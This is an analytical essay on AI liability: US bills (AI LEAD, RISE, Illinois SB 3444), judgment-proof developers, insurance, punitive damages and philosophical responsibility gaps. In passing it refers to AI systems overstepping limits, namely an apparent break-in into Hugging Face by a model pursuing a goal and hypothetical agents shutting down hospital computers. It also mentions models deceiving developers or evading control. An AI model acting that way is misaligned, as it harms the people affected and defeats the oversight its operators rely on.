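American legislators disagree about liability for AI as sharply as European ones do. Some of their bills would make it easier to sue developers, while others would protect developers that publish enough about their models. Scholars have focused more on the possibility that a developer will cause far more harm than it can pay for, which neither kind of bill does much to solve.

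### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. A claimant could win by proving careless design, careless warnings, or a broken promise about the product. The bill also provides for strict liability, under which a claimant could win by proving that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even when somebody misused it in a foreseeable way.

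The bill would settle several questions that OpenAI and the Raines dispute. ChatGPT would count as a product. Its "design" would include the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so OpenAI could not object that nobody had programmed a particular answer. Developers would not have to warn of obvious dangers, but courts would presume that a danger is not obvious to a user under 18.

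The bill also covers financial, reputational and emotional harm, most of which the EU's Product Liability Directive leaves out. The subscriber who lost $50,000 through a wrong tax deadline could claim, as could a woman whom Grok had undressed in a photograph. Contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which would probably rule out a $100 cap. Claimants could also recover their lawyers' fees, which would make small cases easier to bring.

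Deployers would usually not be liable. If the father in the pharmacy example sued both Larch and Harbour, the court would have to dismiss Harbour as long as Larch was in the case and could pay, unless Harbour had substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. If Larch was bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, Harbour could be liable in its place, so deployers would have a good reason to avoid developers that might not be able to pay.

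Under this arrangement, Harbour could get out of the federal case even if it had broken its promise to check medical answers, because carelessness is neither modification nor intentional misuse. The father could probably still sue Harbour for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. Larch might also argue that Harbour is a developer, since the bill's definition includes anyone who codes an AI system and Harbour wrote the app.

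The bill has other drafting weaknesses. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. Claimants who allege careless design must normally show that a reasonable alternative design existed, but it is unclear whether those who claim under strict liability must show this too. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but only individuals and government lawyers may sue, so Hugging Face probably could not. The bill would also apply to new lawsuits over old harms, which could be unfair to defendants and raise constitutional problems, according to National Law Review.

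Durbin argued that the bill "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, pointed out that product liability already covers "everything from car brakes to aspirin". The bill had not moved beyond introduction by August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, and there were no reports of a vote by early December. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

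### The RISE Act

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their model to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a model card, a technical document describing the model's testing and limitations, and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including any constitution and the guidance they give to human raters. They could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

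The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. A developer could also lose immunity if it failed to update its documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw, but only for harm the delay caused. Lummis said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals would still have to check a model's output and stand behind their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025).

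The bill would not affect the father's claim as described so far, because his daughter used the app herself and is not a professional. If she had instead telephoned Harbour, and a licensed pharmacist had asked the app for the dose and repeated it to her, Larch would be immune as long as it had published the required documents and had not been reckless. The father could still sue the pharmacist for negligence, and normally Harbour as her employer. But the pharmacist would not have been negligent if she had followed Larch's documentation and had good reason to trust the answer. If Larch was also immune, the father might have to pay his own hospital bill.

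Immunity is a lot to give developers in exchange for this transparency, since legislators could require them to publish the documents anyway. The bill has also attracted little support. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* listed no co-sponsors in April 2026, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* showed it still in committee in June. It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

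### Illinois and the hundredth victim

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually called SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve weapons of mass destruction, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026.

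A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had not caused it intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol before releasing the model, and had published a report on the model's risks. It could also qualify for this protection by accepting the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice, which most large American developers have already signed.

The threshold would have made it harder for victims of larger attacks to hold a developer liable. If a developer's carelessness contributed to an attack with 99 casualties, the victims could sue the developer for negligence. One more serious injury would make the attack a critical harm, and all 100 victims would have to prove recklessness or intent. The developer's conduct before release would also matter far more than its conduct afterwards. If, after release, it carelessly overlooked signs that someone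 was using the model to plan an attack, it would keep its protection.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is an exaggeration, because the bill left developers liable for smaller harms and for recklessness. None of the shootings, suicides or break-ins now in court would have met its threshold. But a transparency report is useful mainly before a disaster and does not compensate people afterwards.

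The bill missed its last committee deadline and returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). There were no reports by early December that the Senate had revived it. In July Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes its main duties.

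Another Illinois proposal, HB 5044, would make it easier to sue developers and deployers of chatbots. It would define chatbots as products and allow strict liability for the harm they cause. The bill follows a model bill from EPIC, a privacy group, which in May urged a committee to advance HB 5044 (EPIC, 2026).

| Bill | Who would usually pay | Harms covered | What protects a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
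| AI LEAD Act | The developer | Injury, property damage, and financial, reputational or emotional harm | Reasonable care in negligence claims; in strict liability claims, proof that a deployer's substantial modification was the only cause |
| RISE Act | The professional, if careless | Errors in professional services | Publishing the documents and not being reckless |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Anyone else at fault | At least 100 casualties or $1 billion in property damage | Publishing and following a safety protocol, and not being reckless |
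| Illinois HB 5044 | The chatbot's provider | Harm that chatbots cause | Not careful conduct, because liability can be strict |

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $1 billion, so if the developer can remove the risk by spending $500 million, it should.

But a developer worth $300 billion can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders it to pay. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of the harm, its expected loss is $0.3 billion. If it cares only about money, it won't spend $0.5 billion on the precaution, because refusing saves it $0.2 billion on average. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer were worth more than $500 billion.

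Someone is "judgment-proof" if they can't pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such people take too little care and engage in too much risky activity, because others bear part of the loss. Stricter liability rules do not help, since a company that can't pay $1 trillion in damages can't pay it under either negligence or strict liability.

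Negligence can even work better than strict liability here. For example, a cheaper precaution that cost $0.2 billion and halved the risk would be worthwhile, because it would reduce the expected harm by $0.5 billion. A developer that took it would still be liable under strict liability for any harm that occurred, but would owe nothing under negligence if courts regarded the precaution as reasonable care.

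| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Does it pay to take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $0.3 billion | $0.35 billion | No |
| Negligence | $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability with full insurance | $1 billion | $0.7 billion | Yes |

The advantage of a negligence rule depends on courts knowing which precautions were reasonable. The developer of an advanced AI system often knows more about this than anyone else, and some useful precautions may not exist yet. Strict liability gives developers that can pay damages a reason to look for such precautions.

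Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, an eighth of the harm in the example. Its shareholders could lose much more than that, because the company is worth more than its cash. But Mowshowitz also counted about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the suppliers of that computing power might compete with victims for whatever was left.

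### Compulsory insurance

Most American states require drivers to buy liability insurance so that victims can collect even if the driver has few savings. Legislators could require the same of AI developers. If an insurer had to cover the full $1 trillion, it would charge at least $1 billion for a release without precautions. The developer would then rather spend $0.5 billion to remove the risk than pay the premium.

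An insurer has to be able to check whether a developer took precautions. Otherwise it must charge careful and careless developers the same premium, and a careless developer has even less reason to change because the insurer will pay for the harm. Factory insurers can inspect sprinklers and consult decades of fire records. Insurers of AI developers have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen, and would need unusual access to a developer's tests to judge the risk.

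A realistic insurance requirement would also be much smaller than $1 trillion. If the law required $10 billion of cover, a start-up worth $1 billion would face ten times the financial consequences it does now. The requirement would change little for a developer worth $300 billion, which could already pay a $10 billion judgment itself. Compulsory insurance therefore suits moderate harms and small companies better than the disasters that the largest developers might cause.

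Anthropic has told investors that insurance may not be enough. An American company must file a registration statement describing its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its statement publicly on 26 October 2026 and submitted *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. It warned that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning that Nolan (2026) highlighted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

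Anthropic said its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also said that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

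Companies list remote dangers in IPO filings partly because shareholders can sue them for leaving one out, so the warning is not a forecast. Still, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance had already failed to fully cover one claim, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company also disclosed indemnities with no upper limit. The settlement was 0.15% of the harm in the $1 trillion example.

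As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But under the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated, this requirement does not make its directors owe those people a duty. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the requirement, so an injured person would still need an ordinary claim such as negligence.

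### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, recommended compulsory insurance and strict liability for harm from advanced AI. He also proposed a way to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a smaller incident revealed that a developer had risked a disaster too large for it to pay for, courts would award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss.

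Suppose Larch is the $300 billion developer in the earlier example. Its agents shut down a hospital's computers for a day, causing $10 million in losses, and the investigation shows that the same fault could have shut down computers at hospitals across the country. The expected harm from a catastrophe is $1 billion, but under ordinary liability Larch expects to pay only $0.3 billion of it. If the chance of a near miss like this was 1 in 10, the court would need to award $7 billion in punitive damages to add the other $0.7 billion, because a tenth of $7 billion is $0.7 billion. The $0.5 billion precaution would then save Larch $1 billion in expected liability, provided that it also prevents near misses.

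The calculation depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the chance was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $0.7 billion, and if it was 1 in 100, $70 billion. Experts for each side could defend very different figures. A jury's guess might still be better than treating the risk as zero, as ordinary damages in effect do for the part of a loss that the company can't pay.

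American law is a bigger obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that awards of ten or more times the actual damages would rarely be constitutional, and the award against Larch would be 700 times the hospital's loss. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) gives Weil's proposal some support. The court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because TXO's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, which would include nearly all the potential victims of Larch's fault.

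Weil's strict liability proposal would fit more easily into existing law. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and create a serious risk even when everyone is careful. Training the most advanced models could qualify, but using a chatbot probably could not, because more than a billion people use AI.

The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of event Weil had in mind, because it caused a limited loss but may have revealed a much larger danger. But if a developer could owe $7 billion for a near miss, it would have a strong motive to conceal one, and victims don't always notice an intrusion. Large penalties for near misses would therefore need to be accompanied by stronger reporting duties than those in SB 53.

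### One liable party, as in nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accidents and companies would not build reactors without that cover. Each reactor operator must now buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, with contributions capped at more than $150 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

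The insurance also covers anyone else who might be liable, such as the company that designed the reactor. Many other countries make the operator the only party that victims can sue, which lawyers call "channelling". With channelling, victims don't have to work out which company was at fault, and one insurer can cover the risk instead of several covering it for different suppliers.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed a liability system for AI similar to the nuclear industry's. Developers of the most advanced models would have strict, exclusive but limited liability for catastrophic events and would have to insure against it. Trout expected insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, as nuclear insurers have.

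Who should be liable is less obvious in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear law puts liability on the company that runs the plant and protects the reactor's designer. Copying that rule literally would put liability on Harbour and protect Larch, even though Larch trained the model and may run it on its own servers. Trout's choice of the developer makes more sense for models that developers host themselves. But if only the developer were liable, a deployer whose carelessness caused a disaster would owe the victims nothing.

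*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also draws on nuclear power, where operators who fail to secure a plant remain liable for what outsiders do. It argues that AI developers should likewise be responsible for harm even when others misuse their models. The comparison suits stolen model weights, which a developer has to guard much as an operator guards uranium. It fits ordinary misuse less well, because AI developers, unlike reactor operators, give the public access to what they run.

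Kierans and colleagues suggest that a liability cap can encourage companies to adopt strict safety standards, but acknowledge that it does not limit the harm itself. A cap could also make the judgment-proof problem much worse. If a law capped Larch's liability at $16 billion, its expected loss in the earlier example would fall from $0.3 billion to $16 million, and Larch would have almost no financial reason to take the precaution. American reactors can operate under such a cap because a federal regulator licenses them and can shut them down, but no federal agency licenses AI models.

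Required insurance can cover only a small fraction of a disaster's cost, as it did at Fukushima. Japanese law made the plant's operator, TEPCO, solely liable and set no cap on its liability, but required only 120 billion yen of cover. Compensation has exceeded 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the government had to provide the money to keep TEPCO in business.

### The case for shields

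The argument for protecting developers is strongest when they supply something general and can't control what others make with it. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won almost all the cases but spent heavily on its defence and stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) found that the increased risk to suppliers led to a large fall in inventions of new implants. In 1998 Congress limited the liability of suppliers of such materials.

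Similar lawsuits could discourage developers from letting hospitals or small companies build on their models, and patients could lose useful tools. The AI LEAD Act might increase that risk, because it usually directs claims to the developer. But DuPont had not designed its Teflon for use in jaws, whereas Larch trained its model to answer questions about medicines. A developer has a much weaker case for the same protection when its model's own behaviour causes the injury.

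A broader economic argument for a liability shield is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models create. If they must pay for all the harm but can't charge for all the good, they may develop too little. This is a sound reason to support useful research, but a shield is a clumsy way to do it because it gives the most help to developers that would otherwise have paid the most damages, who may not be the ones doing the most good. Grants and prizes could reward benefits without leaving injured people to bear the losses.

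Lummis's bill relies more on an argument about uncertainty. Its findings attribute the slow adoption of AI in the professions to unclear liability. Doctors and their insurers have trouble pricing a risk when nobody knows who will pay. But the AI LEAD Act's findings also cite "unpredictable allocations of liability", which that bill would address by making developers pay. A clear rule for or against developer liability would reduce uncertainty, so this argument can't show which rule is right.

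Legislators can also limit companies' liability and still compensate victims. In 1986 Congress shielded vaccine makers from many lawsuits after several had left the market. It also created a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, to compensate people injured by vaccines. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 includes such a fund. A tax on the use of advanced models could pay for one, though a flat tax would not reward developers for being careful.

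Open-weight models are the hardest case. Developers earn nothing directly from downloaded copies that could pay for insurance. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial modification. But this exemption does not cover changes the developer should reasonably have anticipated, and people remove safeguards from open models so often that any developer should anticipate it. Strict liability for the resulting harm could stop companies from releasing such models at all, which would hurt researchers and small businesses that depend on them.

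That is a good reason to limit strict liability for open models, but not to excuse careless releases. The developer still decides whether to publish and can't reverse that decision. Under a negligence rule, a court could focus on the decision by examining which dangers the developer had tested for, what it had found, and whether it had considered that people would remove the safeguards.

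## Do AI systems leave harms with no one responsible?

Legislators and scholars who disagree about who should pay for AI harms mostly assume that someone can be held responsible. Some philosophers doubt this, arguing that nobody controls a machine that learns, that nobody ends up being blamed when thousands of people build something together, and that the wrong person often gets the blame.

The hypothetical sedative overdose helps test these arguments. It involves a developer (Larch), a fine-tuner (Kestrel), a deployer (Harbour) and a user (the daughter who asked Harbour's pharmacy app about her father's dose).

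In the careless version of this accident, Larch's tests had shown that roughly one in 10,000 answers about doses ignored the patient's frailty, and the company mentioned this only deep in its documentation. Kestrel did not repeat the test after fine-tuning. Harbour removed a question about the patient's age because it put customers off. The daughter tapped past a notice about asking a pharmacist. In the careful version, the companies tested thoroughly, fixed every flaw they found and asked for the patient's age. The daughter followed all the instructions, but the app still named the wrong dose.

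### A machine that nobody controls

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an event only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't.
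3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Society can't realistically do without such machines.
5. There is therefore a growing class of harms for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay.

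The third premise fits a chatbot less well than it fits the lift. Most chatbots don't keep training while they talk to customers. Larch can test the same version of the model that Kestrel will buy, and later updates happen because people decide to make them. But nobody can test a model on every possible question, so some unpredictability remains.

The first premise is very demanding if control means predicting what will happen on a particular occasion. Dog owners can't predict their dogs' behavior that precisely, yet few people would excuse an owner who let a dog with a history of biting run loose in a playground. Matthias accepts that some accidents already have no responsible party. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the cost. Learning machines would make such cases more common.

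### Blame for the release

Larch could not have known that its model would give this woman a wrong answer, but if customers ask 2 million questions about doses a year, it could expect about 200 dangerous answers. It chose to release the model and bury the warning, and one reply to Matthias is that Larch is to blame for that choice. He partly conceded the point in a footnote, writing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise the dangers. In another footnote he objected that statistics about a machine's reliability are no "guarantee against errors". But people judge most risky conduct by how likely it is to cause harm, and they blame a drunk driver even though he can't predict whom he will hit.

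Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm. This seems to describe only the careless version, in which all four parties have something to apologise for. In the careful version, if releasing the model was reasonable given its benefits and the precautions taken, Matthias is right that nobody deserves moral blame for the overdose.

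Matthias is wrong to extend this conclusion to the law, which often makes people pay for harm even when they are not morally at fault. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the father could recover his losses even in the careful version if the app was defective. In California, AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own. A legal gap can remain where a statute requires intention, as hacking law does, but legislators can change that requirement.

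The father might also want to know why the app named that dose, and an insurer could pay him in full without anyone explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that focusing only on liability overlooks other parts of responsibility, including the obligation to answer for what happened.

### Many hands

Even in the careless version, it may be hard to say who at Larch was careless, because thousands of people may work there. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and returned to it in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). On the standard view, people are morally responsible for a result only if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In a large organisation, many people contribute in different ways, often without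 knowing what the others are doing, so it is difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible.

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum identified the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. OpenAI's "as is" clause is a good example of the last. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits the four barriers for machine learning.

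Thompson thinks people give up on individual responsibility too early. A common excuse is that somebody else would have done the same. If that excused one person, it would excuse each of the others, and nobody would be responsible.

Companies can make a similar excuse. If Larch's training and Kestrel's fine-tuning had each taught the model to ignore frailty, either mistake alone would have produced the overdose, and each company could say that the father would have been hurt anyway. Thompson would count both mistakes as causes, because each would have been necessary for the harm if the other company had not made its own.

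Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. An executive at Kestrel who did not foresee that a particular team would skip a test is still responsible if she should have known such mistakes were likely, perhaps because she rewarded staff for launching quickly.

Thompson still finds that the blame individuals deserve after a disaster can add up to less than the harm. He suggests making someone responsible in advance for finding and correcting weaknesses in the organisation's structure. This overseer should be independent and well informed, though he admits that the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. His remedy is also harder to apply to a supply chain. Larch, Kestrel and Harbour have no common boss, so a contract or a regulator would have to create the role.

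Such arrangements seem to be uncommon. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies and report that organisations routinely deploy language models without a named accountable person or body, a traceable record of how an output arose, or a defined route to redress. In the overdose case, the number of people involved doesn't free the companies from blame or liability, but it may leave the father with nobody who has to explain what happened.

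### The nearest human

When responsibility inside an organisation is hard to trace, people may blame whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

Elish notes that operators share control of an automated system with its designers, managers and regulators. Operators often have limited information and little time to act, but they are the most visible people when something goes wrong. Elish concludes that the public, and sometimes the law, may hold them responsible for more than they controlled.

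At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. They had no direct reading of a crucial water level and relied on an indirect one that was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "Human Error" in a front-page headline.

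Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on that plane.

As Elish accepts, the operators and pilots did make serious mistakes. Two famous accidents also can't show how common the pattern is. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had already spent months looking for the cause when the press reported the overdoses.

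In the careless version of the pharmacy case, the daughter is the person most likely to become a crumple zone. She was careless to tap past the notice, but she couldn't have known that Kestrel had skipped a test or that Harbour had removed a question.

Harbour could also create a crumple zone while appearing to make the app safer. Suppose it hires a pharmacist to approve 3,000 answers in an eight-hour shift, which leaves her less than ten seconds for each. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) compares this kind of checking to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph. If she misses the overdose, Harbour can blame her, although it never gave her a realistic chance of catching the error. She then carries too much responsibility, which can make it look as if there is no gap.

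### The wish to punish

The legal scholar John Danaher describes a gap that money can't fill. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, reasons as follows:

1. People who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and many philosophers think they are right to.
2. Robots will cause more and more harm.
3. Robots are unlikely to meet the conditions for this kind of blame, and often no human will meet them either.
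4. People will therefore want to punish someone and find nobody who deserves it.

Danaher considers this gap much harder to close than a gap in liability. In the careful version of the case, for example, Harbour's insurer can pay the father's hospital bill, but it can't serve someone else's prison sentence, and nobody involved deserves one.

A strong wish to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment. Some people near Phoenix may have acted on such a wish when they threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, around the time that an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, though others may simply have disliked the vans. A family may feel the same anger when a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road, but most people would say the driver did nothing wrong.

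If the harm resulted from carelessness, some people at the companies deserve blame, though probably less than a furious family would want. Courts can also fine a company, and as Thompson points out, they don't first have to settle whether an organisation is a moral agent.

### Whether a gap does any harm

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts replies to Matthias into those that deny the gap, those that accept it without much concern, and those that treat it as a serious problem. Tigard (2020) denies the gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that moral responsibility is flexible enough to accommodate new technology. In 2022, the philosopher Peter Königs challenged those who believe in the gap to say more precisely when it occurs and to explain why it matters.

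Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two dying patients. Letting a machine choose between them might spare a doctor years of guilt. But the hospital would still have chosen the machine and the criteria it applied, and the family of the patient who died could reasonably ask the hospital about both choices.

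Königs's second challenge is difficult to answer in the careful version of the case. If the father receives his money and an honest explanation, and the companies fix the fault, it isn't obvious what he loses when nobody deserves blame. The answer changes if he doesn't receive those things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability from gaps in accountability and in people's awareness of their own duties. A gap in culpability may be harmless, but if everyone at a company believes dose safety is somebody else's job, the company will probably hurt more patients.

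### Responsibility by layer

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 try to trace responsibility through the model to the people behind it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that a machine can't learn until a person has chosen what it should optimise. People also choose the training data, the product, the prompts and the supervision. No existing system can replace all of the goals it inherits from these choices with its own. Hilbert concludes that every output goes back to human choices, and that each party's responsibility depends on how specific its intention was and what it knew or should have known.

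He divides these choices into five layers, and the careless version fits them fairly well.

| Layer | What people choose there | Who was careless in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the model should optimise | Nobody, as far as the facts show |
| Training | Data, feedback and fine-tuning | Larch, which left a known flaw in the model, and Kestrel, which skipped a test |
| Deployment | Audience, safeguards and warnings | Harbour, which removed the age question |
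| Use | The question and the instructions | The daughter, who ignored the notice |
| Continuing care | Watching for harm and correcting it | Harbour, if it had ignored earlier complaints |

Hilbert compares a model to a die. The maker of a one-sided die knows which face will land up, while the maker of a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds. Suppose harm follows whenever five rolls in a row give the same number, which happens about once in 1,300 tries. A clear warning might then be enough to shift responsibility to the player. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Larch shaped the odds without choosing any particular answer, and because it buried its warning, it can't pass much responsibility to Kestrel and Harbour.

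Hilbert's layers show that humans were involved, which Matthias never denied. He denied that the people who build learning machines have enough control over them, and the layers don't supply that control. The word "intention" is also misleading, because nobody in the case intended an overdose. The parties differ mainly in what they could foresee, which is the ordinary test of negligence. In the careful version of the case, every party would receive a low grade, and still no one would be morally to blame.

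Hilbert applies his account to the Hugging Face break-in. He argues that when a model behaves unexpectedly in pursuit of a goal, the people who set the goal become more responsible. His argument helps show that OpenAI was careless, but it wouldn't prove the intentional access that American hacking law requires.

A jury also couldn't work out from the layers whether Kestrel's share should be 20% or 40%. Hilbert acknowledges that dividing responsibility along a supply chain is unfinished work. The other three gaps he identifies are the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model, harm that appears only after release, and the slowness of courts. To help with proof, he recommends that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company can show otherwise. He has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, so he has some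 professional stake in these questions.

### Rules about the model's conduct

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) examines how companies and legislators describe failure. Safety frameworks and laws such as California's SB 53 describe it as something a model might do, such as deceiving its developer or evading control. But a model's judgement comes from the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and drafted its constitution, and other people set the thresholds for its safeguards. If investigators treat the model as solely responsible for a failure, they overlook all these people. Singhal reverses Elish's idea of the crumple zone, arguing that the machine then absorbs the blame and protects the humans.

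Singhal compares training to a speed bump, an example borrowed from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The bump keeps slowing drivers long after the engineer who ordered it has left, and nobody thinks the bump made that decision. Training similarly keeps people's judgements in effect in their absence, although it can change those judgements in ways none of them expected. A model that "goes rogue" has broken a rule that people set, and another company's policy might have allowed the same behaviour.

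The paper also argues that most of what developers call safety is really security. An international engineering standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society's values determine what is tolerable. Developers' frameworks mostly check whether a model stays within limits the developer chose. A model could pass every check while the product built on it remained dangerous.

Suppose Larch reports that its model failed to account for frailty and that engineers have retrained it. That report might prevent the same wrong answer. A report of the kind Singhal wants would also include a Kestrel manager's decision to skip a test to meet a launch date, and Harbour's decision to remove the age question after a pharmacist had objected. Including those bad decisions could keep people from repeating them.

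Singhal's criticism applies better to companies' explanations than to the law. SB 53 penalises developers, and California's attorney general rejected talk of "rogue" AI when he sued OpenAI. Singhal acknowledges this distinction, writing that the model absorbs the blame "in explanation if not in law". Singhal also accepts that developers may reasonably start by studying the model, since engineers must know what it did before they can fix it, but objects that developers then judge for themselves whether their safeguards are sufficient.

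Under one proposed remedy, a developer that kept its methods secret would be accountable for every reported harm unless it could show that its model was not to blame. This would encourage openness, but Larch might be unable to clear itself even when innocent, because its engineers can't always explain why its model gave an answer.

### Whether blaming users protects companies

In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that companies weaken the public's ability to hold them to account when they shift attention to users' responsibility. They cite short disclaimers about checking a chatbot's answers, and Sam Altman telling a Senate hearing that OpenAI wanted to trust adults "to be responsible with the tool". Public attention is limited, they say, so debate about individual behaviour crowds out the debate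 about companies and governments that recalls, compensation and new laws depend on.

Maitra and colleagues don't excuse misuse, and they accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases invented by AI. Their evidence for crowding out comes mainly from research on climate debates, where stories about personal lifestyles competed with stories about policy. It is less clear that this has happened with AI. Companies' emphasis on users hasn't stopped families and attorneys general from suing OpenAI, or California from passing SB 53, though there might have been more such lawsuits and laws without that emphasis.

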